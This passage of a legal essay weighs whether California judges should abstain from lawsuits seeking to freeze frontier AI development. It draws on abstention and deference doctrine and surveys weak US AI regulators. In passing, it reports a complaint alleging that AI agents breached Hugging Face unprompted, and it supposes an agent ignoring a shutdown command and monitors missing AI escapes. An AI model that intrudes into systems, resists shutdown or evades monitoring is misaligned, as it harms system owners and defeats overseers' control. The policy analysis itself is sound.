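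California courts also use the doctrine of primary jurisdiction. In *Farmers Insurance Exchange v. Superior Court* (1992), the state's supreme court said the doctrine suspends a lawsuit so that an agency with "special competence" can give its views. The judge in an AI case might welcome such views, but the doctrine applies only if a law gives an agency authority over the issue.

California judges can also abstain from deciding a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because its remedies for private plaintiffs, injunctions and restitution, are at the judge's discretion. According to Feuer (2015) in *Hambrick v. Healthcare Partners Medical Group, Inc*, the usual reasons for abstaining are that the court might have to do an agency's job or settle a complex question of economic policy, or that an injunction might be needlessly hard to supervise when better remedies exist.

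In that case, a patient claimed that a medical group had taken on so much financial risk that it needed a health insurer's license. Neither the legislature nor the regulator had specified how much risk was too much. Feuer held that choosing "an acceptable risk level" was the regulator's job.

Kitching (2007), in *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital*, describes several earlier cases in which courts declined to make such judgments. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, many insurers stopped or cut back on selling new homeowner policies, and a plaintiff asked a court to make 17 of them resume sales. The judges refused because they would have had to work out how much earthquake risk each insurer could bear without going broke. In another case, a trial judge cut a bank's $3 fee to $1.73, which was the bank's cost plus 15%. An appeals court reversed the order, partly because it thought judges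 shouldn't set bank fees.

The decisions aren't consistent. In Kitching's case, nursing homes allegedly gave patients less than the 3.2 hours of nursing a day that state law requires. She upheld a trial judge's decision to abstain because she thought the state health department was better placed to measure compliance. Five years later, in *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco* (2012), another appeals court considered the same requirement and decided it was too early in the case to abstain.

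Courts also disagree on the test for abstention. UCL Practitioner's *New opinion addresses economic abstention doctrine* (2013) quotes a decision that allows abstention only when a case both raises complex issues and would unusually burden the court. Feuer, however, treated these as separate reasons to abstain. The trial judge in Feuer's case observed that the rulings "do not present a tidy pattern".

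### Should the San Francisco judge abstain?

The companies have a good argument for abstention. To freeze "more capable" systems, the judge would have to define capability, decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and weigh the danger against the losses to medicine, business and national defense. This is Feuer's problem of setting an acceptable risk level, with far more at stake. The judge would then have to supervise five companies whose products change every few months.

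The companies can also point to how California's elected officials have handled AI regulation. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. In 2025 he signed a milder law that mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices. A judicial freeze would go much further than either measure.

The nonprofits' best answer comes from *Klein v. Chevron* (2012), a decision Feuer quotes. It held that abstention is generally appropriate only if the plaintiffs have another way to get their complaint resolved. Drivers had claimed that Chevron overcharged them in warm weather, when gasoline expands. A state commission had studied the problem and found that pumps that adjust for temperature would bring consumers no economic benefit. The trial judge abstained because of that report, but the appeals court let the drivers'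 suit continue. The nonprofits can argue that they have even less of an alternative to suing, since no California agency can order a company to stop training a model.

They can also cite cases in which the court only had to enforce a clear rule. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation* (2010), a health plan had refused to pay for certain therapies for autistic children. The appeals court reversed a decision to abstain because the legislature had already chosen the policy and the judge only had to interpret it. Horvitz & Levy's *A trial court may not abstain from adjudicating Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes a similar 2024 ruling about inaccurate doctor directories, in which the judges also noted that the order wouldn't need continuous monitoring.

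The result may therefore depend on which rule the nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking. California already prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and a judge could decide whether the Hugging Face breach violated that law without relying on any theory of AI risk. The companies would reply that the law covers people who act knowingly, and that nobody told the agents to do it. But according to Bot Mutiny, the complaint also describes developing superintelligence as unlawful in itself. No statute clearly forbids that, so the judge would have to create the rule as well as enforce it.

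The judge's most defensible course is probably to abstain from ruling on the freeze but hear the claims about specific intrusions. Even then, *Shuts* suggests that the judge should wait until it's clear what an order would involve. The plaintiffs there had also sought damages, and a court can't dismiss a damages claim by abstaining. The San Francisco plaintiffs want only an injunction, so complete abstention would leave them with nothing. Appeals courts reverse these decisions only for an abuse of discretion, so either choice might survive appeal.

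### Predictions at the frontiers of science

If someone sues over an agency's decision, the judge reviews the agency's work instead of assessing the danger from scratch. In the 1970s the judges of the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of these cases, disagreed about how much science this requires.

The main case was *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline, which the Clean Air Act allowed if emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Lead was a known poison, but people also absorbed it from food, water and paint, and nobody could prove that lead from car exhausts alone had harmed anyone. A panel of three judges rejected the rule two to one, but the full court restored it five to four.

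Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that people can be in danger before anyone is hurt, so the EPA didn't have to prove actual harm. He also thought a less likely harm could justify action if it would be worse, and Justice Ryan later reasoned the same way in the Wilsonville landfill case. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded gasoline.

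Two judges who voted with Wright disagreed about how courts should review scientific evidence. David Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for technically illiterate judges to review the evidence itself. He wanted courts to concentrate on procedure, by making officials disclose their evidence, answer their critics and explain their reasoning, so that other scientists and the public could find the mistakes.

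Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told courts to set aside unreasonable decisions, and that a judge can't recognize one without understanding the subject. He thought judges should learn enough science to follow the argument, but shouldn't replace the agency's conclusion with their own. If they weren't willing to learn it, he would have preferred no review at all to a "charade".

Bazelon's method uses skills that judges already have, but officials can follow every step and still produce a bad forecast. A capable judge using Leventhal's method might catch it. In experiments, many judges missed a confounded study or misread a simple probability, so Bazelon had reason to doubt judges' technical ability. But in 1978 the Supreme Court blocked part of his method by ruling that courts generally can't make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires.

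The justices took deference further in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider radioactive waste when it licensed reactors, and told its licensing boards to assume that waste in permanent storage would release nothing into the environment. Bazelon's court rejected this rule because it kept the boards from considering the uncertainty about whether the waste would stay contained. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere. When an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", she wrote, a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

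More than forty years later, nobody can check the commission's prediction, because the United States has never opened a permanent repository for waste from power plants.

An AI regulator would benefit greatly from this precedent. If it licensed a training run because it found the risk of losing control negligible, or refused the license because it found the same risk too high, a judge would probably uphold either decision, provided that the regulator had considered the evidence and explained its reasoning. Deference relieves the judge of deciding which forecast is right, but it doesn't make either one more accurate. Judges don't defer in this way to a company's own forecast.

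### What changed in 2024 and 2025

For forty years, courts also deferred to agencies on some questions of law. Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), if a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive.

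At the oral argument in January 2024, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example to defend the old rule. She said Congress could "hardly see a week in the future" on the subject, so any AI law would have gaps, and she doubted Congress would want judges to fill them. In her dissent, she listed the rules that will constrain AI among the questions courts would now control.

Her worry is reasonable. If Congress told an agency to prevent "loss of control" over AI without defining the phrase, a judge would now decide whether it covers an AI agent that ignores a shutdown command for ten seconds. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" standards. A court would then check only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly.

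*Loper Bright* did not change how much judges defer to agencies on facts and technical predictions. If the agency found that monitoring misses 5% of escapes, a judge would treat that finding much as before the ruling.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened this kind of deference. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit thought the board should also have studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated O'Connor's words about being "most deferential" to scientific and predictive judgments, and told courts to accept an agency's choices if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

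A court could probably still block something like the 1984 test of engineered bacteria, because the agency in that case had barely discussed whether the bacteria would spread. But a plaintiff who complains that an agency should have studied a risk more widely will now usually lose.

### Who is there to defer to?

At a bar association discussion in September 2026, the new chief judge of the federal court for the Northern District of California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave it to the courts "to figure out how we're going to do this", according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*. The district includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley.

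Several public bodies already deal with frontier AI, but no American one has the job the EPA had in *American Electric Power*.

| Body | Main powers | Can it stop a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (recently renamed) | Tests models that companies choose to share | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigates and sues over unfair or deceptive practices | Only by winning a case about such a practice |
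| California, under its frontier AI law | Collects safety plans and incident reports, and can seek fines | No |
| European Union's AI Office | Demands documents, tests models and enforces EU rules | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

The first of these is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department and relies on companies' cooperation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent institute, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

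The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It is still doing some work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI released in October to help agencies assess the risks of AI in chemistry. A judge could use such a test as evidence, but it doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable.

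The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act before harm occurs. It can challenge a practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the commission has subpoenaed both companies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that it then sought testimony from Anthropic's executives. But the FTC planned for only about 1,100 staff in fiscal 2026 to handle everything from mergers to telemarketing fraud. Congress designed it to protect consumers and competition, and a company could argue that the danger of losing control of AI is outside the agency's remit.

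California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These reports might give the San Francisco judge useful evidence, but the office cannot license or block a model.

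The European Union comes closest to having the kind of regulator that critics of courts want. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more than 125 staff. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an American judge doesn't have to defer to the Commission, and a developer could train a model in the United States and never sell it in Europe.

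### Experts whom a president can dismiss

Since 1935 the Supreme Court had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from being fired without a good reason, so that they could decide technical questions with some independence. The Court ended that protection for the FTC on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), six justices held that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president. In their view, an agency exercises that power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in court.

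The justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of its distinct history. They didn't decide whether a president can directly fire lower-ranking officials whom an agency's head appointed. An agency that licensed frontier models would issue binding decisions to private companies, so Congress probably couldn't protect its leaders from being fired by the president.

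Congress could still limit a president's influence in other ways. It could require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, set a minimum number of members for any decision, or require some votes from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might make an agency slow or unable to act.

Presidents can also influence an agency without firing anyone. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear the White House will soften the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

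Political control is sometimes appropriate, because how much risk a country should accept is partly a question of values, and voters can remove a president who answers it badly. Judges can also be subject to politics. Federal judges serve for life, but the two AI suits are in state courts in Florida and California, where trial judges have to stand for election.

### Are agencies always better placed?

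The case for leaving these decisions to agencies alone is strongest when the agency has capable staff, good data and a duty to act. Agencies often lack at least one of these.

An agency may do nothing, and courts usually won't review its decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. The Supreme Court treated that decision as a matter for the agency in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The fluoride plaintiffs got further only because an unusual statute let a judge reconsider their petition from the beginning. People who fear frontier AI have no such statute. In September President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply.

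An agency with a clear duty can come to depend on the companies it regulates, a problem known as capture. The Federal Aviation Administration has decades of accident data and many skilled engineers, yet it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later blamed both Boeing's concealment and the agency's weak oversight. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more, because they employ most of the people who understand the newest models. A court depends on the same people, but opposing lawyers can cross-examine them.

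Agencies may also lack the expertise that is supposed to justify deference. Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the government has dismissed hundreds of volunteer scientific advisers since Trump took office. CAISI's annual budget is only about five times what the breast implant panel and its lawyers cost in the 1990s, unadjusted for inflation, though the panel reviewed published research on a single product and CAISI is supposed to test every important new model.

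These failures count against a rule that judges should always wait for an agency, particularly when the agency has no authority over the question. They don't show that agencies do worse than courts on average. The EPA was right to act on lead in gasoline, and it could do so for the whole country at once.

### A missing regulator doesn't make a judge an expert

Someone who prefers agencies can accept all this and still oppose the lawsuits. Congress's failure to create an AI regulator doesn't give the judge in San Francisco any more knowledge of AI or make the judge more competent to decide how much risk is acceptable.

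Legislators may also have left the gap deliberately. Ginsburg wrote that a law can reflect Congress's considered judgment even if it permits emissions until the EPA acts. Legislators who require AI companies to disclose risks but not to stop work may have decided that the drawbacks of a halt would be too great. A judge who orders one anyway overrides that choice, and may also reduce the pressure on legislators to pass a better law.

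The objection that judges should defer to expert agencies is right that agencies are more competent to assess these dangers, and I don't see a convincing answer to it on how much catastrophic risk to accept.

 

But a court can't avoid the subject entirely. If the judge dismisses the case, the companies will keep choosing the level of risk themselves, and Gillette and Krier argued that managers have reasons to accept too much. Judges can also answer many of the questions in the two suits without a regulator. They routinely decide whether someone broke into a computer system or misled customers.

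A judge who restricted development could make the order temporary, perhaps lasting six months or until a legislature gave some agency the power to review new models. That would work like primary jurisdiction, except that the court would be waiting for an agency that doesn't exist yet. If the legislature hadn't acted after six months, the judge would have to decide whether to renew the order, with the same evidence problems as before.
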